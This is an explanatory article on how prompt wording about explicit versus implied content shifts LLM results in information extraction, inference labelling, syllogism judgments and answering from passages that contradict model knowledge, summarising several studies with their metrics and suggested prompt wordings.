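The usual expectation is a trade. "Only what is explicitly stated" should remove items that the model made up or guessed, which raises precision, and it should lose items that the text only implies, which lowers recall. For extraction, the definitions are

> precision = correct items returned / all items returned
>
> recall = correct items returned / all items wanted

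Researchers often combine the two in a score called F1, their harmonic mean, which works out as

> F1 = 2 × correct items returned / (all items returned + all items wanted)

Suppose a company wants to extract facts from a batch of complaint letters. The letters contain 100 relevant facts, of which 60 are stated and 40 implied. For example, "I have now rung four times" implies that the first three calls didn't solve the problem. The counts below are invented.

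| | "Only what is explicitly stated" | "Include what is implied" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated facts returned | 54 | 55 |
| Implied facts returned | 4 | 28 |
| False items returned | 2 | 17 |
| **If the company wants all 100 facts** | | |
| Precision | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| Recall | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| F1 | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| **If it wants only the 60 stated facts** | | |
| Precision | 90.0% | 55.0% |
| Recall | 90.0% | 91.7% |
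| F1 | 90.0% | 68.8% |

The model's output is the same in both halves of the table, but a different prompt scores better in each half because the answer key, the list of items that count as correct, has changed. If the key includes implied facts, a model that follows the instruction "only what is explicitly stated" will appear to miss a great deal, while a model that correctly infers 28 implied facts will appear to have made them up if the key leaves them out. A low score can therefore mean that the prompt and the key use different rules.

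Guessing can also raise F1, because extra items increase it whenever the fraction of them that are correct is more than half the current F1. Here the looser prompt returned 40 more items than the strict one, and 25 more correct ones. F1 would still have risen, from 72.5% to 73.0%, if only 15 of the 40 had been correct. That would probably not be an improvement for a company that sends an apology and a refund for every item on the list.

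The expected trade-off also depends on the model finding nearly everything the text states. Older models, at least, did not. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025), researchers asked three models to extract nine explicitly stated variables from 112 sources. Precision was between 0.89 and 0.95, but recall ranged from 0.67 for Mistral Large 2 to 0.88 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models very likely do better. Still, a model can miss items that require no inference, and a looser scope word won't recover them.

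### Three prompts for the same hospital notes

Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, compared three prompts on discharge summaries, the notes doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. All three prompts requested the same 17 flags, such as whether the patient lives alone or had an acute kidney injury, each with the value "yes", "no" or "not documented". They also requested one or more reasons for the admission from the same list of 47, with one marked as the main reason. The prompts differed in format and in their scope words.

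| Prompt | How it sets out the task | Scope words |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | A continuous description | "Only extract what the note explicitly or strongly implies" |
| Evidence-first | Find the relevant text, then answer from it | "Only the note's actual text counts as evidence" |
| Questionnaire | A separate question for each field | Answer "yes" if "the note explicitly states the feature is present" |

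The prose prompt is oddly worded, since read literally it lets a note "explicitly imply" something. Murin presumably meant that the note must either state a thing or strongly imply it. Parts of the prompt are stricter. For instance, it forbids the model from inferring money problems from a patient's ZIP code, and it accepts a non-medical delay in discharge only if the note explicitly documents one.

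Murin ran the prompts on a smaller and a larger version of GPT-5.4. On the flags, two prompts typically agreed with a kappa of 0.69 for the smaller model and 0.68 for the larger. The prompts rarely produced opposite answers. In a sample of 6,500 notes, 1.9% of the disagreements between prompts on the smaller model were between "yes" and "no", 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented", and 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented".

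That last group is about what a reader may infer from an omission. If the summary of a routine hernia operation doesn't mention shock, another doctor will assume there was none, because a colleague would have mentioned it. All three prompts forbid this ordinary implicature by telling the model to answer "not documented" when the note doesn't say. The questionnaire goes furthest by warning against answering "no" just because "the course looks uncomplicated". Even so, the outputs differed most on this point. When Murin merged "no" and "not documented" after the fact, the number of disagreements fell from 24,523 to 7,688, and kappa rose to 0.81 for the smaller model and 0.91 for the larger.

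Merging any two categories removes some disagreement, so part of that improvement is automatic. Nearly all the remaining disagreements are between "yes" and "not documented". The choice between "strongly implies" and "explicitly states" should matter most for these, because a strongly implied condition is a "yes" under the first wording and "not documented" under the second.

The smaller model's counts of admission reasons fall in the order we would expect if the scope words had an effect: an average of 1.83 reasons per note with the prose prompt, 1.62 with the evidence-first prompt and 1.49 with the questionnaire. But the prose prompt also told the model that "over-tagging is a minor error", and the corresponding instructions in the other two prompts did not. That sentence could have raised the count even if "strongly implies" had no effect.

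For the main reason for admission, switching prompts changed the larger model's answer on 11% to 12% of notes and the smaller model's on 26% to 32%. Switching models while keeping the same prompt changed the answer on 46% to 48%. Random variation is unlikely to explain these differences, because Murin used the setting that makes a model choose its most probable output each time.

These figures describe the combined effect of format, length, examples and scope words, so the scope words might account for most of it or almost none. Murin had no set of correct answers to compare with, so the study measures how much the output changed, not whether it became more accurate. The prompts were also no longer independent of one another by the main comparison. An early draft of the questionnaire differed from the other two so often that Murin had a model revise it, which cut the targeted disagreements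 from 547 to 75. Three hospitals writing their own prompts from scratch might well see larger differences.

Scope words can also cover less of a task than their author intended. The questionnaire's strict rule covers only questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "not documented". Mental status has a different set of answers, including "intact", and the model treated a missing assessment as "intact" more often with the questionnaire than with the evidence-first prompt.

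### When the text leaves things unsaid

Extraction can also go wrong because of how the text is written, whatever the instruction. In several studies, researchers compared stated with unstated information without changing the instruction. These studies help show what allowing a model to infer can achieve.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyDx*, gave models the records available when a patient moved from the emergency department to a hospital ward, and asked for the diagnoses. Another model had checked which of the recorded diagnoses the evidence at that point supported. Of the supported diagnoses, 43% appeared by name in those early records, meaning that the records contained the full title or every significant word of it. The table shows how many of the named and unnamed diagnoses the systems found.

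| System | Named in the record | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| Models with no training on the task | 37–65% | 3–31% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, after training on the task | 74% | 56% |
| Copying the diagnoses of the most similar earlier patient | 22% | 8% |
| A clinician | 45% | 48% |

Diagnosing a patient requires inference, so these models had about as much permission to infer as anyone could give them. They still found far fewer of the unnamed diagnoses than of the named ones. The models built for medicine did worst, at 3% to 6%, below the result of copying from a similar patient. The clinician did about equally well on both kinds. Li and colleagues take this to mean that whether a diagnosis appears by name depends on how the record was written, not on the patient, and that it has little effect on an expert working from the findings.

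The percentages in the two columns above don't fit the paper's main results, in which GPT-5.5 found 77% of the supported diagnoses and the clinician found 68%. No mixture of the two columns can produce averages that high, so the table is better evidence that a gap exists than of its size. The definition of "named" is also narrow. A record that says "CAD" does not count as naming coronary artery disease, although any doctor would read it that way. The share of diagnoses that a model could copy out or expand from an abbreviation is therefore somewhat above 43%. Even so, a prompt that limited the model to diagnoses stated in the record would exclude a large share of the correct answers.

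Stramiglio, Schimmenti and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit Biographies*, controlled the text more tightly. They took 10,000 people from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o write two descriptions of each person, one that stated a chosen fact and one that only implied it. The explicit description of the actor Vincent Rodriguez III includes "he is a famous television actor", while the implicit one includes "showcasing his talent in various television productions". They then asked a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, a question about the fact. It gave no answer for 1.3% of the explicit texts and 14.6% of the implicit ones. Its answers for the implicit texts were also further from the correct ones, and sometimes vaguer, such as "actor" instead of "television actor".

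The model may have left answers out because it couldn't work out the person's job, or because it worked out the job but the text didn't state it. Permission to infer would help only in the second case. Some of the correct answers could also have come from memory, since the people are real.

The researchers then trained three small models, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, to choose among five film and theater occupations. The table shows the models' accuracy on the implicit texts.

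| Model | Trained on explicit texts only | Trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.1% | 90.7% |
| Phi-1.5 | 58.1% | 92.5% |

Stramiglio and colleagues conclude that models have trouble with implicit texts mainly because they were trained on too few of them, not because of how they are built. The improvement is large, but the test probably overstates it. After training on both kinds, all three models did slightly better on the implicit texts than on the explicit ones, which is hard to explain if implied facts are harder to find. One model wrote all the descriptions from one set of instructions, and the small models may have learned its usual ways of hinting at a job, which are more regular than those of human writers.

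Recent models can recover a good deal of unstated material in at least some fields. *Premise Recovery in Software Design* (2026) tests whether a system can find the premises behind a software design decision. Two simple methods of comparing texts found about half of the stated premises but only 2 of the 16 implied ones. Language models did much better. Of 11 premises that shared little wording with the decision, Qwen3.8-27B found 8.3 on average, while plain word matching found none. Still, 17 of the 18 model setups found a smaller share of the implied premises than of the stated ones. The test had only 16 implied premises, so the exact rates could easily shift.

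### What permission to infer can and cannot do

None of these studies compared a prompt that allows inference with one that forbids it, but they imply that scope words permitting inference can only add inferences the model is able to make but was leaving out. In the example of the complaint letters, the strict prompt returned 4 of the 40 implied facts. If the model can work out only 12 of them, "include what is implied" can raise the number to at most 12. Pressing the model for more after that will more likely produce false items than true ones.

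Besides permitting an inference, a prompt can explain how to make it. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* compares giving the model a summary of Grice's theory with asking only for the answer and with asking it to think step by step. According to the title, the theory improves understanding of implied meanings. A model may therefore have an ability that it doesn't use until a prompt describes the method. Training can achieve more than prompting, as the small models in the *EarlyDx* and biography studies show. Havaldar and colleagues also found that models trained on examples of implied conclusions could recognize such conclusions in other text collections and subject areas.

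Even if a model can infer what a text implies, the instruction has to say which of the implied things to include, because a text usually implies more than anyone wants to extract. For example, *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task of inferring causal links with a short text in which athletes spend extra time training, coaches notice better attitudes, and results exceed expectations. A reader will probably conclude that practice raised the athletes' confidence and improved their results. The text doesn't say so, and a strict reader could object that one thing merely followed another.

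The researchers collected 292 academic papers that each contain a diagram of causes and effects. They removed each diagram and direct references to it, told the models how many factors it had, and asked them to reconstruct it from the text. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached an average F1 of 0.535. On the links between factors, its precision was 0.853 and its recall only 0.305. The models tested were leading ones at the end of 2025, and newer ones may score higher.

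Precision was high for a task that depends so much on inference, partly because the scoring accepted a link if either the diagram or the text supported it. Across the models, 85% to 90% of the links had some support in the text, but only 17% to 33% matched a link in the diagram. Saklad and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at causal reasoning, and point out that giving them the names of all the factors hardly helped, with the best F1 for links at 0.551. That is a reasonable conclusion, but the figures also fit another explanation. A paper of 40,000 characters supports many causal links, and the model had to guess which 37 or so its authors had drawn.

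The study also found that scores fell by about half between the most and least explicit texts. This says less about implied information than it seems to, because the measure of explicitness groups stated and implied factors together and sets them against factors that the text doesn't mention at all. In the least explicit papers, a model often had to come up with a factor that wasn't there to infer. (The researchers report that the pattern also holds under a stricter definition.)

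### Saying whether implicit cases count

People who label text by hand must also decide what to include, and they normally work from written guidelines. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 linguistics students label sentences from TED talks. The students marked whether a sentence expresses a feeling, judges someone's behavior or character, or evaluates a thing, and were to label it non-evaluative if it was "purely factual or neutral". The talks contain both explicit and implicit evaluations, but the sample words for each category are openly evaluative, such as "happy", "unfair" and "boring".

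The invented sentence "The company sacked 300 people the week before Christmas" states only facts, but most readers will hear a judgement in it. Using those definitions, one student could defend labelling it factual, and another could defend labelling it a judgement of the company. Unless the guidelines specify whether implicit judgements count, each student has to make up a rule.

Earlier research that Imamovic and colleagues discuss suggests that this matters in practice. Toprak and colleagues, who labelled opinions in consumer reviews, kept a separate category for opinions that reviewers express as facts. In a study of metaphors in film reviews by Fuoli and colleagues, annotators agreed least about implicit evaluation. The students in the TED study did not reach high agreement either. Implicit cases may be one reason, but there are other possible reasons: most of the students were not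 native speakers of English, the categories overlap, and the class had no time for annotators to discuss their differences.

A guideline or prompt can often clarify what counts as implied by giving one example on each side of the line. Stramiglio and colleagues give three examples. "Gaia works as a doctor at City Hospital" states her job. "Gaia wears a white coat and sees patients daily" strongly implies it. If we know only that Gaia ran through an emergency room corridor while reviewing charts, she might be a doctor, a nurse or a student. A prompt that says "include what is strongly implied, such as the white coat, but not the corridor" leaves much less to the model's judgement than "strongly implied" alone.

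The table suggests wordings for some common tasks. They follow from the evidence above, but none of these studies compared them directly.

| Task | Suggested wording | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction for an audit or a court case | "Record an item only if the text says it outright or in a plain paraphrase. Copy the sentence that says it." | Misses everything implied |
| Screening, where a person will check each item | "Include what the text states or strongly implies. Mark each item as stated or inferred, and quote the evidence." | More false items to check |
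| Yes-or-no fields in medical notes | "Answer 'no' only if the note rules it out. If the note is silent, answer 'not documented'." | "No" and "not documented" may shift when someone rewords the prompt |
| Causal links | "List only links that the text presents as causal", or "Include links that the events suggest", with an example of the detail wanted | The strict version misses unstated causes, and the loose one can mistake sequence for cause |
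| Opinions and emotions | "Count a factual sentence as evaluative if the speaker clearly means it as praise or criticism", with examples | People agree less about these cases |

Marking each item as stated or inferred also lets the user decide later which items to keep. Murin could merge "no" and "not documented" without running the models again. If the models had used a single label for both, separating them would have meant going back to the notes, and the full collection has 331,793 of them. But Murin's results show that a model may not draw an extra distinction consistently. Murin therefore suggests asking about documentation in a separate field, so that an unstable answer there doesn't affect the answer about whether the patient had the condition. The same arrangement would suit "stated" and "inferred", with one field for the diagnosis and another for how the model got it.

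## Instructions about what follows from a text

A user can give a model a statement and ask whether it follows from a text, instead of asking the model to list what the text implies. Researchers call this task natural language inference. The model reads the text, called the premise, and the statement, called the hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels: "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it does neither.

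Many pairs are easy for people. In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2023), for example, "Her brother was singing" entails "Someone was singing". "Jane thinks that Bill bought bread" is neutral towards "Bill bought bread", because Jane may be wrong. On 1,100 pairs of this sort, the majority of three human judges chose the expected label 97.55% of the time.

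Other pairs depend on what "follows" means. On a strict standard, a hypothesis follows only if there is no possible situation in which the premise is true and the hypothesis false. A looser standard asks what a typical reader would take to be true after reading the premise. The two standards give different labels to this pair:

- Premise: Maria came in shaking her umbrella.
- Hypothesis: It was raining.

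The umbrella makes rain likely but doesn't prove it, so the label is neutral under a strict standard and entailment under a looser one. The question "Does the second sentence follow from the first?" alone doesn't specify which standard to use, so the model's standard may differ from the answer key's.

Even the strict standard needs some background knowledge, since "Jack is a dog" entails "Jack is an animal" only for a reader who knows that dogs are animals.

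### Prompts that emphasise one label

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, tested how far a single sentence in the prompt can move these labels. They gave three small models the same pairs from SNLI, a large collection based on photo captions. The scores imply a sample of 500 pairs. Each model labelled every pair under four prompts, which differed only in one sentence:

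| Prompt | The sentence that changes |
|---|---|
| Plain | Asks which of the three labels fits |
| Entailment | "Focus on whether the premise provides enough support to make the hypothesis true." |
| Contradiction | "Focus on whether the premise contains information that makes the hypothesis false." |
| Uncertainty | "Focus on whether the premise leaves the hypothesis underdetermined." |

All four prompts also defined the labels in the same words, so the experiment tests a change of emphasis, not a switch from the strict standard to the looser one.

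Kim and colleagues use two main measures of the effect:

> frame sensitivity = pairs that get at least two different labels across the four prompts / all pairs
>
> bias shift = share of answers with a label under the prompt that emphasises it − share with that label under the plain prompt

Frame sensitivity shows that labels changed but not in which direction. A model that picked labels at random would score about 96% on this measure. Bias shift measures the direction of the change. If a model answers "contradiction" for 150 of the 500 pairs under the plain prompt and for 200 under the contradiction prompt, the shift is +10 percentage points.

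| Model | Frame sensitivity | Shift to entailment | Shift to contradiction | Shift to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) | 57.0% | +23.8 | +13.4 | +26.6 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 24.4% | +0.2 | +8.0 | +16.2 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 35.0% | −4.6 | +10.4 | +23.6 |

The contradiction and uncertainty prompts moved labels in the intended direction in all three models. The entailment prompt clearly did so only in SmolLM2. In Qwen3 the shift was one pair in 500, and in Mistral it was in the opposite direction. Kim and colleagues conclude that prompts tend to move answers towards the relation they emphasise, which is fair for two of the three prompts.

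The phrase "enough support" may explain the exception. It draws attention to entailment, but it also sounds like a test the premise has to pass. Under that prompt, Mistral correctly labelled 89.2% of the neutral pairs, up from 77.2%, but found only 5.4% of the contradictions, down from 18.7%. Both changes are consistent with the model requiring stronger evidence before choosing a label other than neutral.

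Prompts that shifted labels in the intended direction often made them less accurate. The uncertainty prompt lowered every model's accuracy by 5 to 10 points. With it, Qwen3 correctly labelled more of the neutral pairs (97.0%, up from 89.2%) but far fewer of the contradictions (53.6%, down from 80.7%). The standard of entailment may again be part of the reason, because SNLI's labels generally assume that both captions describe the same scene. On that assumption, "A man is asleep" and "A man is playing the guitar" contradict each other, although a strict reader could say that they describe two different men. A prompt that stresses what the premise leaves open encourages the stricter reading. The contradiction prompt, by contrast, raised Mistral's accuracy from 62.4% to 71.0%, because Mistral had been missing most contradictions.

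A small shift also does not necessarily mean that a model disobeyed the prompts. The prompts specify what to focus on, not which label to prefer, and the correct label is the same under all of them. A model that carefully considered the emphasised relation and always answered correctly would therefore score zero on both measures. Qwen3, the most accurate of the three models, shifted the least.

In a second experiment, the models judged whether a set of sentences supported a claim, refuted it or did neither. The support prompt told the model to look for supporting evidence and to choose SUPPORTS if it directly supported the claim. This time the shift was positive in all three models, at 14.4, 2.0 and 4.0 points. Naming the label may explain the difference, though the task also differed. The matching refutation prompt raised the share of refuted claims that Mistral caught from 10.8% to 29.9%,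 but cut the share of supported claims it recognised from 70.7% to 37.7%, and overall accuracy fell.

Kim and colleagues wrote only one sentence for each emphasis, and they say that future work should try paraphrases. Earlier research suggests that wording matters. *The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023) compared near-synonyms in prompts for five long-outdated models. Its inference prompts included phrasings such as "this implies that" and "you can infer that". On one set of pairs, LLaMA 30B averaged 42.4% accuracy when the prompts used "entailment", 54.4% when they used "implication", and 55.2% when there was no instruction.

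On a second set of pairs, the same swap made almost no difference to LLaMA (55.4% and 54.8%). It also made almost no difference to an instruction-tuned model of similar size. Leidinger and colleagues could not explain such differences by how common, ambiguous or long the wordings were. "Imply" might lead a model to accept more hypotheses, since it is looser than "entail" in ordinary English, but accuracy scores can't show whether it did. Basmov and colleagues also reworded their prompt and found that accuracy changed but stayed low, so a better synonym did not fix what those older models got wrong.

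### Valid arguments with false conclusions

Logic has a sharper version of the question. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Whether the premises are in fact true is a separate matter. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, use this example of a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

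1. All mammals walk.
2. Whales are mammals.
3. Therefore whales walk.

To check the argument, suppose that both premises are true and pick any whale. It is a mammal by the second premise, so it walks by the first. The same reasoning works for every whale, so the argument is valid. The conclusion is false only because the first premise is false. The right answer is therefore yes to "Does the conclusion follow?" and no to "Do whales walk?"

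An argument can also be invalid when its premises and conclusion are all true, as in "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." If mice replace roses, the premises are still true but the conclusion is false.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Someone with this bias rejects the argument about whales and accepts the one about roses. Evans, Barston and Pollard described the effect in people in 1983, and language models show it as well. Researchers usually measure it by comparing accuracy on two groups of arguments:

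> belief bias = accuracy where logic and belief agree − accuracy where they conflict

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Twelve did better when logic and belief agreed, and the average gap was 10.8 points. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and as much as 46.9 for the weakest. Every prompt told the models that a syllogism is correct "if the conclusion follows from the premises", but this evidently did not keep belief from influencing the weaker models' answers.

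However, some of that gap may not be belief bias. Half of the syllogisms use invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and the study codes their conclusions as unbelievable. A valid argument about blargs therefore counts as a conflict between logic and belief, although nobody has beliefs about blargs. Such arguments make up about half of the conflict group. A model could appear biased on this measure only because it tends to reject arguments that contain unfamiliar words.

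Worked examples did not help either. A prompt with four of them, including one with a believable but invalid conclusion, lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average compared with a prompt that had none.

### Telling a model to set its beliefs aside

Telling the model to assume that the premises are true, or to ignore whether the conclusion is true, can reduce the influence of background knowledge, sometimes by a lot. But the experiments give no good reason to think that these instructions eliminate it.

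The clearest comparison comes from a related task, in which models confirm beliefs that a speaker has stated. If someone says "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia" and asks whether they believe it, the right answer is yes, but a model may check the fact instead and answer no. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) tested an added instruction that either forbade or required fact-checking. With the verb "believe", forbidding it raised accuracy on false claims in every model, though by varying amounts. Requiring it lowered accuracy on false claims for every group of verbs tested.

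This is good evidence that wording can cause background knowledge to intrude or reduce how much it does. But repeating back a stated belief takes almost no reasoning, so the result may not extend to syllogisms, which take some.

For syllogisms, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried a prompt that told models to ignore meaning, realism and plausibility and to reason step by step. They tested six open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their main score penalises accuracy for bias:

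> bias-penalised accuracy = accuracy × (1 − belief bias)

A model with 95% accuracy where logic and belief agree and 65% where they conflict has a belief bias of 30 points. If the two groups of problems are equal in size, its overall accuracy is 80% and its penalised score is 0.80 × (1 − 0.30), or 56%.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Step by step, ignoring plausibility | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
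| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 96.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 95.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79.4 | 86.8 | 97.0 |
| Average of all six models | 58.1 | 72.0 | 97.0 |

Steering changes the model's internal activity directly while it processes the argument. The high scores with steering suggest that the models could separate logic from plausibility, but that the prompt didn't get them to do so reliably. Mistral-7B hardly responded to the prompt. The improvement in the other models may not come from the words about plausibility, because the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, which can help by itself.

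Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, come closest to testing wording alone. They wrote 5,000 valid syllogisms in Japanese whose conclusions contradict common beliefs. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o correctly accepted 79.5% of them. The researchers then took 100 it had got wrong and asked about them again in several ways.

| Prompt | What is different about it | Right answers out of 100 |
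|---|---|---|
| Casual | Chatty phrasing | 3 |
| Basic | Nothing | 5 |
| Polite | Courteous phrasing | 65 |
| Logic | Warns of a possible conflict with belief and asks for a strict focus on logic | 76 |
| Step by step | Asks for an analysis of the premises before the answer | 87 |

The instruction about logic raised the score from 5 to 76, but the polite prompt, which mentions neither belief nor strictness, raised it to 65. Most of the improvement could therefore come from something other than the request to set beliefs aside. With 100 items, the remaining difference of 11 is at most weak evidence that this request helped. The differences between prompts also shrank when the instructions were in English and the syllogisms stayed in Japanese.

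The design also puts the basic prompt at a disadvantage against any other, because the sample contains only cases where the basic prompt failed. And since every argument is valid, the right answer is always "yes", so a wording that made GPT-4o more agreeable would score just as well as one that made it more logical. Telling the two apart would require running the same prompts on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, like the one about roses.

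Newer models needed no special wording on this test. With the basic prompt, GPT-5-mini accepted 99.7% of the arguments and Qwen3-32B accepted 99.6%. The amount of reasoning mattered more for GPT-5-nano, which scored 98.8% at its medium reasoning setting and 69.2% at its lowest with the same prompt. A user who wants to know whether a conclusion follows from its premises may gain more from letting a model reason longer than from telling it to assume the premises are true.

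A 2026 competition on the problem, SemEval Task 11, scored systems on accuracy and on how little believability affected their answers. One entry, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), asked the model in one prompt whether the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. This is almost exactly the wording in question, but the prompts it compares also differ in other ways, so the effect of the wording is unknown. Chowdhury, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026), in *AbstractReasoner at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, compared prompting, symbols, steering and further training, and got their best result from a combination that included training and prompts.

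Several entrants relied less on the model to ignore its background knowledge. FregeLogic adds a formal check of validity, and *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reduces each argument to its structure, which removes the content that the model might have background knowledge about. A user can do something similar by hand, writing "All X are Y; all Z are X; therefore all Z are Y" instead of the argument about whales.

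Maraia and colleagues also tested their six models on syllogisms that used letters instead of words. The published ratios imply that the models got at least 4% to 14% of these wrong, depending on the model. Those errors can't come from beliefs about whales or roses, so an instruction to ignore such beliefs wouldn't have prevented them.

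## Telling a model to follow a passage that contradicts what it knows

The argument about whales requires a model to accept a false premise for the sake of logic. Many everyday instructions require something similar when they tell a model to answer from a passage that names, for example, the wrong singer or capital. Models from 2023 followed such instructions only some of the time. Current models nearly always follow them when the passage is one plain sentence about a harmless fact. They are less reliable when the passage is implausible or dangerous, and a true passage about the wrong year can also mislead some models.

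### Asking for Bob's opinion

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of getting GPT-3.5 to follow a passage with an altered fact. One passage named Bosco instead of Lady Gaga as the half-time singer at the 2017 Super Bowl.

The table shows the memorization ratio, which is lower when the model followed the passage more often. For the reading questions, the model has to give a fact, and for relation extraction it has to identify how two people or things in a text are connected, such as a person and an employer.

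| Prompt | What it adds | Reading questions | Relation extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | 35.2% | 22.5% |
| Attributed | "based on the given text" | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| Instructed | A written instruction before the passage | 17.7% | 17.1% |
| Opinion | "Bob said" before the passage, "in Bob's opinion" in the question | 11.0% | 20.5% |
| Opinion and instruction | Both of these | 9.1% | 15.9% |

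The phrase "based on the given text" halved the ratio for reading questions but slightly raised it for relation extraction. The written instructions lowered it for both. The one for reading questions was "read the given information and answer the corresponding question", which a program had chosen from several candidates because it worked well on a sample. It didn't tell the model to base its answer on the text, but it lowered the ratio about as much as the phrase did.

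In the paper's main result, the ratio fell by 32.2 percentage points to 3.0% for reading questions and by 10.9 points to 11.6% for relation extraction. This result used the last prompt in the table with up to 16 worked examples in which the right answer was a false fact from a passage. The examples accounted for most of the drop, since adding them to the plain prompt lowered the ratios to 7.0% and 14.8%. Examples with true facts instead raised the plain prompt's ratio on reading questions to 53.3%, perhaps because they gave the model no reason to prefer the passage to its memory.

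Zhou and colleagues explain why attributing the claim to Bob helps by comparing it to how people answer questions. Someone can say from memory who sang at the Super Bowl, but has to listen to Bob to know what Bob thinks. Attributing the claim to a speaker also removes the conflict between obeying the instruction and telling the truth, just as "The leaflet gives Sydney" does. Lady Gaga sang, so "Bosco" is a false answer to "Who sang?", but it is the true answer to "Who sang, in Bob's opinion?" On the Super Bowl question, GPT-3.5 answered "Lady Gaga" under the first three prompts in the table and "Bosco" under the two that mention Bob.

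That can't be the whole explanation, because "Based on the given text" also attributes the claim, and it worked less well. Attributing the passage to Bob made a difference of only two points in relation extraction. The altered Super Bowl passage also still mentioned *Joanne*, a Lady Gaga album, so a careful reader had reason to doubt the claim about Bosco whoever was speaking. When the passage was true, combining Bob with an instruction reduced right answers only slightly, from 92.1% of responses with the plain prompt to 90.5%.

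### "Might have" and "if"

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, separated mistakes caused by background knowledge from mistakes in reading by writing three versions of 50 simple statements. In the first version of one statement, Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights, which is true. In the second, she fought for immigrants' rights, which contradicts what models know. In the third, the Zogloxians fought for women's rights, and models know nothing about them because the researchers made them up.

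With plain statements, Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-4 (under one of its two prompts) did about equally well on all three sets. GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 under its other prompt, did much worse on the contradicting set, though they rarely replaced the passage's answer with the real one. When models got a plain statement wrong, 93% of the errors were refusals to answer. The other 7% were answers from memory, such as "The Euro" when the text gave the Deutsche Mark as Germany's current currency.

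The researchers then weakened the statements with "might" or "if", as in "The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights" or a sentence beginning "If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights". Neither establishes what the Zogloxians fought for, so the right response to "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" is now that the question can't be answered from the text. Every model did far worse on these sentences. In about 95% of its errors on the weakened imaginary statements, GPT-3.5 answered as if the "might" or the "if" weren't there.

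Background knowledge made models more likely to overlook a "might" when the claim it weakened was true in the real world. When the claim was false, most models declined to answer more often, which counted as correct. But they also declined more often when the false claim had no "might" in it, so they were probably reacting to the false claim rather than to the word "might".

Basmov and colleagues tried adding instructions such as "ignore your own world knowledge". They report substantial gains for most models, shown only in a chart, but no model became perfect, and sentences with "might" and "if" remained the hardest. This is what one would expect if most errors came from misreading, because telling a model to rely on the text doesn't help if it already does so but overlooks "might". Most models improved further when the researchers also asked whether the text contained evidence for the answer,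 which addresses the misreading directly.

### How newer models respond to a false sentence

The models in both studies are now outdated. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) ran a similar test on eight newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the prompt told them to answer only from a document that contradicted their knowledge, they gave the document's answer 95% to 99% of the time and never gave the answer from their own knowledge.

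*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found the same with five models and also tested them without such an instruction. Its questions are mostly about films and books, and its false documents are single sentences such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the director was Gus Trikonis). The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The two middle columns are based on about 450 questions and the last two on 100.

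| Model | Sentence only, no instruction | Sentence shown after the model has answered | "Based ONLY on the following document" | "Use your own knowledge, not the document" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

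GPT-3.5 gave the substituted answer to only 71.9% of Zhou and colleagues' reading questions when the prompt said "based on the given text". Newer models surely follow such instructions more reliably, but the new test is also easier because its passage is a single, confidently worded sentence with no leftover clues like *Joanne*.

"Only" also had little room to increase acceptance here, because four of the five models accepted the false sentence at least 96% of the time with no instruction. The instruction to use background knowledge changed their behavior far more, and it is the better test of whether scope words control a model.

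The study's purpose was to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. In one, models kept their own answers about 47% of the time, and in another they accepted a false passage about 96% of the time. The study's account is that researchers had mixed up three situations, and it makes a different prediction for each:

- When a model sees only a passage, the result depends mainly on how coherent and convincing the passage is.
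- When the model has already given its own answer, the result depends mainly on how well it knows the fact.
- When the instruction names the source to use, the result depends mainly on the instruction.

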